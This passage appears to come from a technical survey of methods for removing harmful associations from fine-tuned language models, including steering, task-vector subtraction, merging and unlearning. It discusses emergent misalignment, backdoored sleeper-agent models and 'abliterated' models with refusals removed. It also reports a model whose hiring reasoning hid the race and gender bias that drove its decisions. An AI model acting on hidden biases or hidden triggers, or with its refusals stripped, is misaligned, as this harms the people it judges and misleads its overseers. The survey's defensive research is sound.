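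He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, worked out what happens then. They study image models, but the algebra applies to any hidden states. Suppose that half of a set of texts are about nurses and half about electricians, and that 90 per cent of the nurses and 10 per cent of the electricians are women. Let c₁ and c₀ be the covariance between hidden state and gender among nurses and among electricians, and let m₁ and m₀ be the two professions' average hidden states. Then

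Cov(X, Z) = ½c₁ + ½c₀ + ¼(0.9 − 0.1)(m₁ − m₀)

Linear erasure sets the left side to zero. If the professions still have different averages, the final term is not zero, so c₁ and c₀ must cancel it, and gender must remain readable within at least one profession. In an invented example along a single direction, nurses average 1 and electricians average 0.

| Average position | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
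| Nurses | 0.78 | 3.00 |
| Electricians | −2.00 | 0.22 |
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Women and men have the same average overall, so a linear probe trained on everyone does no better than a constant guess. A probe restricted to nurses finds a gap of more than 2 between women and men. The edit could close this gap only by giving the two professions the same average, which would hide the profession from linear classifiers too. Whenever the useful category and the sensitive attribute are associated, linear erasure must either leave a gap within categories or hide the category from linear classifiers, as He and colleagues prove.

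In a realistic test on chest X-rays, the useful category was a collapsed lung and the sensitive attribute was a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. After LEACE, a linear probe for the tube had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to compute the edit. But an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube with a nonlinear classifier, with an AUC of 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis, compared with 0.870 before the edit. The AUC of a linear classifier for the collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731, though a nonlinear one lost only about 0.02. Across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, between 91.5 and 97.3 per cent of the leakage within categories remained, depending on the image model.

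He and colleagues also tried erasing the attribute separately within each category. That brought the linear classifier for the collapsed lung back to 0.865, but nonlinear attackers did about as well as before, at 0.767. This method also deliberately keeps the link between category and attribute, so in the nurse example it would preserve the stereotype the developer wants to remove. A hiring tool, by contrast, compares candidates for the same job, so any trace of gender that survives within a profession could affect who gets an interview.

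### Editing race and gender out of hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks tried an edit on that task in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They gave models real résumés, varied the candidate's name to suggest race and gender, and asked whether to offer an interview. With a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by at most about 2 percentage points in the open models. Adding a real company's name, location and description of its culture, or telling the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, produced gaps of up to 12 points. The gaps consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

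The experiment tested only finished releases, so it can't show whether the bias came from pretraining or from the makers' tuning. The bias runs in a similar direction to the asymmetries that Fulgu and Capraro attributed to tuning. The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

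To compute the directions, Karvonen and Marks used short artificial scenarios, not résumés. They averaged the hidden states over every token for each group and took the difference, after dividing each component by how much it usually varies. This avoids a practical difficulty with LEACE in chat models, which is that the method needs labels and nobody has labelled each token of a document by the concept it carries. Their edit then moves every hidden state to a chosen point b along the direction u:

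h′ = h − (h · u − b)u

The value of b is midway between the two groups' average scores. Plain ablation uses b = 0, which can be far from any value the model normally computes. If one group averaged 10 along u and the other 14, ablation would move both to 0, while the midpoint edit would move both to 12. This difference mattered in early trials, where ablation worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

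Karvonen and Marks applied the midpoint edit for race and gender at every token and every layer. In the realistic settings, it reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 in all. It also worked when the only hint of race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college. This is good evidence of robustness, because the directions came from different texts with more explicit signs of race. Karvonen and Marks also describe earlier work in which Nguyen and Tan roughly halved racial bias in two smaller models with a related method, but that edit transferred poorly between prompt formats.

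The edit changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points in settings that were already unbiased. Its effect on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, varied between models.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

For these decisions, the edited models come close to the standard of robust outputs, where instructions failed. They don't meet the standard of erasure, and Karvonen and Marks don't claim they do. An edited model may still associate nursing with women. The experiments also covered only two racial groups and two genders, and hiring is a favourable case because a fair decision rarely requires knowing a candidate's sex. A model writing a story has to keep track of which character is "she", and the same edit might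 well interfere with that.

### Is there one direction for malice?

Emergent misalignment comes from fine-tuning, and OpenAI had already suppressed it in GPT-4o by steering with individual features. If every kind of harmful fine-tuning used the same direction, a developer could compute it once and ablate it from any affected model without knowing what was wrong with the training data. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues found evidence that this might work. They computed a direction from a version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fine-tuned with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, then ablated it from that model and two others fine-tuned from the same base model. Misaligned behaviour fell sharply in all three.

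The result comes from a narrow set of models. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), all the fine-tuned models in that work were low-rank fine-tunes of a single released model. Their shared direction could therefore reflect their common starting point and training method. Soligo and colleagues themselves noted that one direction can be effective even if the underlying representation has several dimensions.

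Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested the idea more widely in Qwen2.5-32B. Their direction is the average hidden state on misaligned answers minus the average on aligned ones. They first added it to the hidden states of a model that shared only pretraining with the source model. About 2.8 per cent of answers became misaligned, compared with 1.1 per cent for random directions of the same size. The effect is small, but it shows that the direction can cause misalignment in a model that was never trained on the harmful data.

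They then tried ablation on a model that had learned from bad medical advice.

| Direction ablated | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 21.4% |
| The model's own, in the most effective group of layers | 9.8% |
| The model's own, in every layer | 3.1%, with less coherent text |
| A random direction | about 22% |
| The direction from an insecure-code model | no reduction |

The failure of the insecure-code direction is evidence against a universal repair. Drake and Eberstadt compared the directions for four harmful datasets, after correcting for the fact that hidden states vary more in some directions than in others. The code and medical directions had a cosine similarity of 0.27, and the other pairs had similarities between 0.03 and 0.12. Directions from models trained on the same code with different random seeds had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. Without the correction, the directions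 for financial and sports advice had a similarity of 0.57 instead of 0.04, so uneven variation in the hidden states can alone make two directions look alike.

Li and colleagues had also doubted that a single concept explains emergent misalignment, though in their experiments it was the medical and code directions that were unrelated. The two studies used different models and measures, and neither gives developers much reason to expect that a direction found in one faulty model will repair another.

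Computing a model's own direction also has a drawback, because it requires enough misaligned answers to average. One of Drake and Eberstadt's models gave only one misaligned answer among 251 coherent ones, too few to estimate a direction. A developer whose model gives misaligned answers only to prompts that resemble the harmful data would face the same problem until someone found those prompts.

The direction's role also depends on how the developer fine-tuned the model. Fine-tuning on insecure code with a rank-32 LoRA adapter made 3.4 per cent of answers misaligned. Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, made 0.3 per cent misaligned with the same data. LoRA moved the hidden states towards the misalignment direction, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it. On a second set of texts, both methods moved the instruction-tuned model's hidden states away from the direction, but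 full fine-tuning moved them further.

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small LoRA adapter has too little capacity to learn flawed coding as a separate skill, so training uses the existing misalignment direction as a shortcut, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the skill directly. Training on bad medical advice produced misalignment under both methods, at rates of roughly 22 per cent with full fine-tuning and 25 to 28 per cent with LoRA. They think this data is so close to general malice that a model learns the malice along with the advice. This explanation is tentative, since their direct measure of closeness barely separated the datasets and the two methods have hardly been compared outside one family of models. It would still explain why ablating a direction can repair one fine-tuned model but not help another trained on the same data.

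### Steering during training or afterwards

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions of this kind that represent character traits. The method needs only a description of the trait. The model answers questions under prompts that encourage the trait and under prompts that discourage it, and the vector is the difference between the average hidden states in the two cases. They proposed either subtracting the vector whenever the fine-tuned model runs, or adding it during fine-tuning and leaving it out afterward, which is called preventative steering.

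Adding a harmful trait's vector to the hidden states during fine-tuning can keep the model from learning that trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, with the vector added, the model no longer needs to shift in that direction to fit the data. Suppose that harmful data is easiest to fit when hidden states score 4 along the vector, and that the base model scores 0.

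| Added during training | Shift learned by the weights | Score when people use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| −4 | 8 | 8 |

Subtracting 4 after ordinary training also gives a final score of 0, but the developer must do it every time the model runs. It also moves hidden states that the fine-tuning never shifted, which can damage unrelated answers. Preventative steering avoids both problems, but the developer has to use it during the harmful fine-tuning, so it can't repair a model that is already faulty. A developer with a faulty model can use it to make restarting the fine-tuning safer when the data may still contain some harmful examples.

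It also requires a suitable vector. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) compared its own method with preventative steering, which added the vector to every token at a single layer, at strength 1 or 5. For emergent misalignment, it built vectors from three prompts and reported the best result. To choose among such vectors, a developer would need a test for the harm.

Drake and Eberstadt tested the case in the example's third row by subtracting the misalignment direction while training on bad medical advice and removing the edit afterwards. Misaligned answers rose from 19.2 to 28.4 per cent in the 32B model and from 24.2 to 49.7 per cent in a 7B version. Subtracting random directions didn't raise the rate at either size. Training apparently compensated for the subtraction by pushing the model further towards malice, consistent with the example's arithmetic.

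Ablating the direction during training had the opposite effect on a model learning insecure code. After training, with the ablation switched off, 2.0 per cent of the model's coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1 per cent when Drake and Eberstadt ablated a random direction instead. They conclude that removing the direction helps when it is a shortcut to a task whose harm is hidden, but can backfire when the data is openly harmful.

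That may be right, but the two experiments differ in more than the data. The code experiment used ablation and a LoRA adapter, while the medical one used subtraction and full fine-tuning. With subtraction, training can compensate by shifting the model further along the direction. Ablation prevents this by holding the score at zero however far the weights shift. Ablating the direction during training on the medical advice would help show which difference matters.

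Drake and Eberstadt also used Chen and colleagues' procedure to build a persona vector from the model as it was before the harmful fine-tuning. Adding the vector to that model made 11.5 per cent of its answers misaligned, but ablating it from the model trained on bad medical advice did not reduce misalignment. Adding a direction can therefore cause a behaviour even if removing that direction doesn't stop it. The test doesn't rule out Chen and colleagues' own method, because it ablated the vector at particular layers, whereas they subtract a multiple of it.

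### When the edit suppresses the wrong thing

A bias score can fall without the edit having suppressed the bias. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 machine-learning workshop paper, tested steering to reduce social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype, and the overall scores didn't show this. According to the paper, this may be because fine-tuning concentrates the hidden states along fewer directions, so a stereotype's direction overlaps more with those for other things.

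The cause is only a hypothesis, but the finding applies to the models that a developer would want to repair. It doesn't contradict the hiring results, because Karvonen and Marks moved scores to a midpoint instead of shifting every hidden state by the same amount, and they checked that overall acceptance rates hardly changed. A developer who steers a fine-tuned model needs a similar check on answers that the edit should not change.

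Steering also works poorly when nobody knows what triggers the harmful behaviour. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors (triggered behaviours like those of the sleeper agents) in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built a general-purpose direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect sleeper agents with a probe, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

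A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone using a suspect model wouldn't know the trigger. Conditional misalignment is probably hard to remove for a similar reason, since its cues come from the harmful data. A developer who still has that data could compute a direction from prompts that resemble it, and would have a much better chance of removing the association than an outsider using a generic direction.

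Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. A small disturbance can build up over the hundreds of tokens in an essay, whereas a multiple-choice answer is only one letter. Karvonen and Marks measured the hiring edit's general side effects with MMLU, which is multiple-choice, so the 0.1-point loss doesn't establish that the edited model writes as well as before.

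### Who can rely on such a repair

Editing the hidden states leaves the weights unchanged, so the association returns at full strength whenever the edit isn't applied. A company that runs the model on its own servers can apply the edit to every request, and its users cannot switch it off. This takes little compute: one dot product and one subtraction per direction for each token and layer. The company must make sure that every copy of the model includes the edit. It should also recompute the directions after any further fine-tuning, since even models trained on the same data end up with somewhat different ones.

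Such a company can also choose when to edit, which is harder to do with changes to the weights. It could remove race and gender from the hidden states while the model screens résumés, and leave them in place when it answers a medical question or writes a story.

A customer who fine-tunes a commercial model through its maker's service usually can't access the hidden states, so only the provider can apply the repair. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the repair. People already edit published models, and Harabor and colleagues counted more than 9,000 on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the direction behind refusals.

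Those models don't need an edit at every run, because their makers changed the weights. A developer can build a protective edit into the weights in the same way, which at least ensures that every downloaded copy includes it. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports that such weight changes persisted through routine fine-tuning, but that the behaviour they were meant to suppress sometimes came back.

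## Can an association be removed by editing the weights?

A change to a model's weights stays in every copy of it, and one such change needs no examples and no training. If θ_base stands for the base model's weights and θ_ft for the fine-tuned model's, the difference between them is the task vector:

τ = θ_ft − θ_base

Subtracting the task vector τ from the fine-tuned weights θ_ft restores the base model, apart from rounding error. After a LoRA fine-tune, detaching the adapter does the same, because the adapter's contribution (α/r) · BA is the task vector. Either method removes any harmful association that fine-tuning added.

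Subtracting the whole task vector also removes everything useful that fine-tuning added. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that, for the kind of network it studies, the model left after this subtraction very probably has a larger error on the fine-tuning task than the fine-tuned model had. Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a model to process claims, and the model also learns to distrust claimants with foreign names. Subtracting the vector would remove that distrust but also make the model worse at processing claims.

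The insurer wants to subtract only the harmful part, and there is some evidence that this may be possible. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco et al., 2022), which introduced task vectors, reported that subtracting the vector for one task made a model worse at that task and changed its behaviour on other tasks very little.

Removal can be exact if the developer trained a separate adapter on the harmful examples and trained it last. Detaching that adapter restores the earlier model. If the developer trained the harmful adapter first, detaching it is only an approximate repair, because the later adapter was trained with the harmful one in place. Most developers train on one mixed dataset and get one set of changes, so they have no separate harmful adapter to detach.

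### Why the sum does not reveal its parts

In a model with only two weights, fine-tuning could produce a task vector of (3, 2) in at least two ways.

| | Useful part | Harmful part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Second case | (1, 2) | (2, 0) | (3, 2) |

Subtracting (0, 2) is a perfect repair in the first case, but in the second it removes most of the useful part and leaves the harmful part untouched. Infinitely many other pairs also add up to (3, 2), so nobody can tell from the weights alone which pair is right. The developer needs other evidence, such as examples of the harm or a second model for comparison.

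The estimate of the harmful part from that evidence may overlap the useful part. Suppose the first case is true, but the developer's estimate is (1, 2), perhaps because the harmful examples also taught the model something about the format of a claim. Subtracting λ times the estimate leaves (3 − λ, 2 − 2λ).

| λ | Useful part left (originally 3) | Harmful part left (originally 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
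| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −1 |

Removing all of the harmful part also removes a third of the useful part. Subtracting more makes the harmful part negative, so a model that had learned a stereotype could end up with the opposite one.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, give a general condition for avoiding such damage. If a change v to the weights is small, the model's output f on a prompt x changes by about

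v · ∇f(x)

where the gradient ∇f(x) measures how sensitive the output is to each weight. Subtracting v leaves a useful task alone if this product is zero for every prompt in the task. In the example, the useful task depends only on the first weight, so its gradient is (1, 0), and the product with (1, 2) is 1. The researchers prove that the condition holds when two tasks rely on separate internal features, and add that real tasks often share features. A stereotype about nurses and accurate knowledge of nursing probably share a good many.

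### Estimating the harmful part

One way to estimate the harmful part is to make a copy of the model worse on purpose. Dige, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning*, did this to reduce stereotypes that Llama 2 7B had learned in pretraining. They fine-tuned the model on stereotyped sentences and abusive online comments, took the resulting task vector, and subtracted 0.6 of it from the original model:

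θ_new = θ_base − 0.6 · (θ_biased − θ_base)

Before the edit, the model preferred the stereotyped sentence in 66.7 per cent of test pairs, where 50 per cent would be neutral. The edit lowered this to 58.8 per cent, removing a little under half of the excess. The model's perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, increased only slightly, from 8.79 to 8.89. To repair a faulty fine-tuned model in the same way, a developer would subtract the vector from θ_ft instead.

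The other way is to compare a safe model with a less safe version of it and use the difference as a guide to where safety lies in the weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether this can separate harmful from useful learning. They fine-tuned open chat models on 80 per cent maths problems and 20 per cent harmful answers. They also subtracted each model's pretrained weights from its chat weights, found the main directions of that difference, and removed those directions from the fine-tuning update.

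In Qwen2.5 7B, the mixed training raised accuracy on maths problems from 74 to 81 per cent and the average harmfulness of answers from 1.30 to 1.96, on a scale from 1 to 5. Both increases shrank together as the researchers removed more of the update. Removing the main safety directions reduced the models' maths ability more than removing random directions did, but reduced harmfulness by about the same amount. The weight changes from purely harmful and purely mathematical training overlapped each other more than either overlapped the changes from the makers' safety training.

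Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that no linear method can cleanly separate safety from general learning. However, they mostly tested directions taken from existing training runs. Someone might still find a better direction by searching for one that doesn't affect useful tasks.

### Side effects in robot policies

Subtraction's side effects are easy to see in a robot because it either completes a task or fails. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested subtraction on a model that controls a simulated robot arm and had learned ten tasks, such as opening a drawer. For each task, they also had an expert model trained only on that task, which gave them a much better estimate of what to remove than most developers would have. They subtracted one expert's task vector at a time and then ran all ten tasks.

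Subtraction nearly or completely removed five of the skills while the robot's other skills partly survived. It failed to remove three more, and for the last two it removed the skill but wrecked the rest as well. The team then chose the best strength for each of the five successful edits and tested them from new starting positions. After each edit, the robot failed at the removed task in all 20 attempts, but the other nine skills kept on average only 52 per cent of their former success rate, ranging from 78 per cent for the best edit to 4 per cent for the worst. Every edit also badly damaged at least one skill with no obvious connection to the target.

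Removing several skills did more damage to those that remained. With two removed, the remaining skills succeeded 10 per cent of the time, and with three or more removed, the robot could do nothing. A developer with several harmful associations to remove might have the same problem.

The damage was also hard to predict. The skills interfered even though the ten task vectors were nearly perpendicular to one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.011. The condition that Liu, Yin and colleagues give concerns how sensitive the outputs are to a change, so nearly perpendicular vectors can still affect the same behaviour.

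For one skill, the team compared subtraction with other ways of removing it. All of them reduced the target to zero.

| Method | Average success on the other nine skills |
|---|---|
| No edit | 93.3% |
| Subtracting the task vector | 73.9% |
| Gradient difference (training to forget one skill and keep the rest) | 88.3% |
| Training again without the skill | 95.6% |

These were ordinary, harmless skills, and small errors build up as a robot moves, so editing might damage a chat model less. But errors can also build up over a long written answer. A developer who tested only the removed behaviour would have counted all five edits as successes.

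### Merging with a safer model

Model merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case as a weighted average:

θ_new = (1 − β) · θ_ft + β · θ_safe

If the safe model is the base model, the merged weights are θ_base + (1 − β) · τ. Merging then shrinks the useful and harmful parts of τ by the same proportion, so it helps only if the harmful behaviour fades sooner than the useful skill. Merging with a different safe model adds new information about what to change.

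The two models need a common origin. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a bound on how much worse an even average of two trained models can be:

loss of the average − average of the two losses ≤ (L/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

L measures how sharply the loss can curve, and the last term is the squared distance between the two sets of weights. Models fine-tuned from the same base have weights that are close together, so the bound is tight. Networks trained separately may also represent the same feature in different positions, so averaging them mixes unrelated features. A developer therefore can't repair a faulty Llama model by averaging it with a safe Qwen model.

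Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, compared merging with other repairs. Their library, SafeTune, collects dozens of published methods and scores them on the same tests. They fine-tuned chat models on ordinary data about subjects such as maths, law and code, which made most of the models less likely to refuse harmful requests. One repair then adds a safety vector, the difference between a model with extra safety tuning and the original chat model:

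θ_new = θ_ft + λ · (θ_aligned − θ_base)

The figures below are average refusal rates on seven sets of requests that a model should refuse. The last column gives the rates after a repair that trains the faulty model to forget harmful answers.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Original | Fine-tuned | Safety vector added | Trained to forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% |
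| Llama 3.1 8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 99.1% |

Adding the vector takes seconds and worked very well when fine-tuning had done little damage. After more serious damage, it recovered much of the loss but left the models below their original level. Several repaired models refused far more often than the originals, so the repairs did more than undo the fine-tuning. Refusal rates on harmful requests can't show whether these models also refuse harmless ones.

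The effect of adding the safety vector depends heavily on its strength. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 8,000 medical consultations cut its refusal rate on one test from 87.0 to 57.5 per cent. Adding the vector at a fifth of full strength raised the rate to 72.0 per cent and barely changed the model's score on medical questions (50.6 to 50.0 per cent). In a separate run at full strength, the refusal rate fell to 13.5 per cent and the medical score to 20.7 per cent. A method that merges only selected layers also reached a refusal rate of 72.0 per cent, with a medical score of 53.1 per cent, and took about four seconds.

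The case closest to a harmful association is a model that Seth and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions. They gave it prompts designed to provoke unfair lending and counted how often its answers relied on characteristics such as sex or religion.

| Stage | Refuses harmful requests | Gives biased reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.5% | 66.7% |
| After fine-tuning | 87.5% | 95.8% |
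| After the weight repair | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| After the weight repair and steering | 97.5% | 83.3% |

After the weight repair, the model refused more dangerous requests than it had before fine-tuning, but its answers remained almost as biased as they were before the repair. The bias percentages are all consistent with a set of 24 prompts, and if that was the number used, the repair changed one answer. A developer who checked only whether the repaired model refused dangerous requests would have concluded that it was safe. Safety vectors of this kind come from training on general preferences for helpful and harmless answers, which may have included very little about lending. Much of the bias also predated the fine-tuning, so subtracting the whole task vector would still have left two-thirds of the answers biased.

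### A patch trained to leave other tasks alone

A company that fine-tunes models for many customers has a further difficulty, because one editing strength rarely suits every model. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) applied an older merging method called RESTA at the same strength to two customers' models, one fine-tuned on harmful answers and the other on summarising conversations. Raising the strength increased the first model's rate of safe answers from 10.5 to 74.4 per cent, but lowered the second model's summarising score from 50.4 to 6.3.

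Their own method searches for a better vector. It trains a LoRA adapter, the patch, by repeating two steps:

1. Fine-tune the model a little further on a batch of harmful answers and a batch of ordinary tasks, with the patch switched off.
2. Freeze the model, switch the patch on, and train only the patch, so that the combination refuses harmful requests and still does the ordinary tasks.

The patch therefore has to work on a series of increasingly damaged models. The company trains it once for each base model, then adds it to every customer's fine-tuned model without further adjustment.

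Patched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B models gave safe answers 100 per cent of the time when they had been fine-tuned only on harmful data, and at least 94 per cent of the time when the customer's data mixed harmful answers with a useful task. With the mixed data, performance on the task stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the unpatched model's. SafeDelta, which suppresses suspicious components of the customer's update, left models trained on the mixed data about as safe but cut one Llama model's maths accuracy from 40 to 2 per cent.

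The choice of vector seems to matter more than the rule for adding it. When Li and colleagues replaced RESTA's own vector with their patch, the best trade-off they report for RESTA improved from 74.4 per cent safe answers and a summarising score of 6.3 to 97.8 per cent and 46.3. This partly answers Ponkshe and colleagues. Directions taken from an ordinary safety-training run overlap with useful learning, but training can find a patch that mostly avoids this overlap.

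Like re-alignment, the patch leaves the harmful update in the weights and adds a correction, which here is a strong tendency to refuse. All the safety questions were harmful requests, so the test can't show whether a patched model also refuses innocent questions, such as ones about poisons. The researchers leave such finer judgements to future work. A stereotype would be harder to patch this way, because a model shouldn't refuse to write about a nurse in a bedtime story.

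### Editing selected weights

Another approach changes only the weights that seem responsible for the association. *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) traces gender bias to the MLP modules in the lower layers, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. It treats each weight matrix W as a memory that takes an input vector k, such as the representation of "nurse", and returns an output vector v = Wk. A series of these matrices gradually turns a neutral vector into a biased one.

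On this view, a developer can replace what one matrix returns for one input. The smallest change that makes it return v* for the input k is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk) · kᵀ / (k · k)

The edit also shifts the output for any other input k′ by (v* − Wk) · (k · k′)/(k · k). The shift is zero only if k′ is perpendicular to k. The representations of "nurse" and "midwife" are probably far from perpendicular, so editing one would also affect the other, which could be helpful or harmful.

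In tests, selective edits have often performed worse than edits to the whole model. Dige and colleagues compared subtraction with a method that changes only the weights whose gradients differ most between a stereotyped answer and its alternative. Updating a quarter of the weight vectors in Llama 2 7B lowered the stereotype score from 66.7 to 61.3 per cent, a smaller reduction than subtraction achieved, and raised perplexity from 8.79 to 10.80. The selective method reduced bias more than subtraction on two of the three other models tested, but it always damaged fluency more.

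*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested BiasEdit, a model-editing method, on Llama 3 8B. The model chose the stereotyped sentence 67.7 per cent of the time before the edit and 45.2 per cent afterwards, slightly below the neutral 50 per cent. The edit also lowered the model's score for preferring sensible sentences to irrelevant ones by 26 points, from 94. On a small GPT-2 model, the same method lowered that score by less than 3 points.

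A behaviour may also be spread across too many layers for a local edit to remove. When Wang and colleagues limited their subtraction to one band of layers in the robot model, the target skill kept 91 per cent of its success on average, compared with none when they edited every layer. This suggests that finding a few responsible neurons won't always be enough, though it doesn't prove that the skill is spread out, because editing fewer layers also changes the model less.

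### Unlearning and the relearning test

Machine unlearning usually starts from examples of what the model should forget and trains the model on them in reverse. Ordinary training lowers the loss on its examples. Gradient difference raises the loss on the examples to forget while lowering it on examples to keep:

L = L(keep) − L(forget)

A second method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), scrambles the hidden states instead:

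L = ‖h(forget) − c · u‖² + α · ‖h(keep) − h₀(keep)‖²

Here h is the hidden state at a chosen layer, h₀ is its value before unlearning, u is a fixed random direction, and c and α are constants. The first term pushes hidden states for the unwanted material towards a meaningless point, and the second keeps those for other material where they were.

Unlearning can work very well on standard stereotype tests. Liu and colleagues trained an adapter on Llama 3 8B to make stereotyped sentences less likely and their counterparts more likely. Their method swaps the two sets whenever the score for one kind of bias drops below 50 per cent, so that the model doesn't acquire the reverse stereotype. The stereotype score fell from 67.7 to 51.7 per cent, while the score for sensible sentences fell by only 0.4 points. The same adapter, attached to the Instruct version of the model without further training,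 lowered its stereotype score from 66.0 to 50.8 per cent.

An adapter that works on both versions is good evidence that they share the stereotype's representation, as we would expect if the stereotype was learned in pretraining. Liu and colleagues also claim that ordinary fine-tuning cannot modify such biases, but the experiment doesn't test this. A score near 50 also shows only that the outputs are clean.

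A stricter check is a relearning test, in which the researcher trains the repaired model further on ordinary data and sees whether the removed content comes back. If it comes back even though the new data didn't contain it, the repair had only hidden it. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, reported such a test on hazardous biology knowledge. They applied several unlearning methods to Gemma 4, an open model from Google, then trained each version on 250 million tokens of general instruction data from which they had removed the life-science material. They measured the knowledge with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores 25 per cent.

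| Version of Gemma 4 | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| Gradient difference | 28.6% | 77.4% |
| RMU | 29.2% | 60.8% |
| Removable experts | 33.6% | 41.3% |

The first two repairs, gradient difference and RMU, looked nearly perfect before the further training. That training taught the model little or no biology, yet it undid almost all of gradient difference's effect and more than half of RMU's. The original model gained nothing from the same training, so the knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

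The last row shows the team's own method, which uses the structure of a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The team added eight new experts to every layer, copied from experts used much more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. During training, hazardous text could change only the new experts, and ordinary text only the old ones. The team then deleted the new experts and used a light round of RMU to clean up what remained.

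Deleting weights is a more convincing form of removal than adjusting them, but the result has limits. The team put the new experts back for the further training and deleted them again afterwards. The 41.3 per cent figure therefore shows that a developer can continue training a model and still remove the knowledge at the end. It doesn't show what would happen if someone fine-tuned the public version, which lacks those experts.

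The method also worked less well on another model, Intern-S2, where the score rose from 29.6 to 55.0 per cent. Deleting the experts had only lowered the score from 79.4 to 64.3 per cent, and the RMU clean-up then lowered it to 29.6. RMU on its own is easy to reverse, which may be why the score rose so much afterwards. The advantage was small for hazardous knowledge of cybersecurity in Gemma 4, where the final score was 34.0 per cent with removable experts and 35.7 with RMU.

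### Relearning a behaviour or a stereotype

These figures concern knowledge from pretraining, which may be more deeply embedded than a disposition learned from a few thousand fine-tuning examples. Wang and colleagues tested relearning of a behaviour by retraining their robot model on a skill they had subtracted from it. After 250 steps it succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts, while a model that had never learned the skill still failed every time. So the subtraction seems to have masked the skill, as with the bilingual model that quickly relearned Korean. The test covered one skill and one training run. If the comparison model also lacked the other nine skills, some of the difference could come from the first model's general practice at controlling the arm.

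In their main experiments on stereotypes, Liu and colleagues measured the repaired models without training them further, so the near-neutral scores don't show whether further training would bring the stereotypes back. Seth and colleagues say it is an open question whether repairs remain stable under repeated fine-tuning.

A relearning test is hard to interpret for a stereotype from pretraining, because ordinary text contains the stereotype, so a model could learn it again from the new data, and no version of the model exists that never had it. Both problems are easier to solve when the association came from fine-tuning. For example, a researcher could repair one of the clinical models that Wang, Bau and Wallace trained to give women a diagnosis of arthritis, then train both the repaired model and the base model on clinical questions that don't contain that pattern. If the bias reappeared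 only in the repaired model, the repair had only hidden it. A second test could reintroduce a few biased examples and compare how fast each model learns the bias.

### Which edits avoid training

Some of these edits involve no gradient steps, the small adjustments by which training changes a model. Others are themselves a form of training.

| Edit | Gradient steps on the faulty model | Training needed elsewhere |
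|---|---|---|
| Detaching the adapter or subtracting the whole task vector | No | None |
| Averaging with the base model | No | None |
| Subtracting an estimate of the harmful part | No | A second fine-tune on harmful data |
| Adding a safety vector | No | Safety tuning of a reference model |
| Adding a TRACE patch | No | One training run per base model |
| Attaching an adapter that reduces bias | No | Unlearning on a related model |
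| Gradient difference, RMU and similar unlearning | Yes | None |
| Removable experts | Yes | None |

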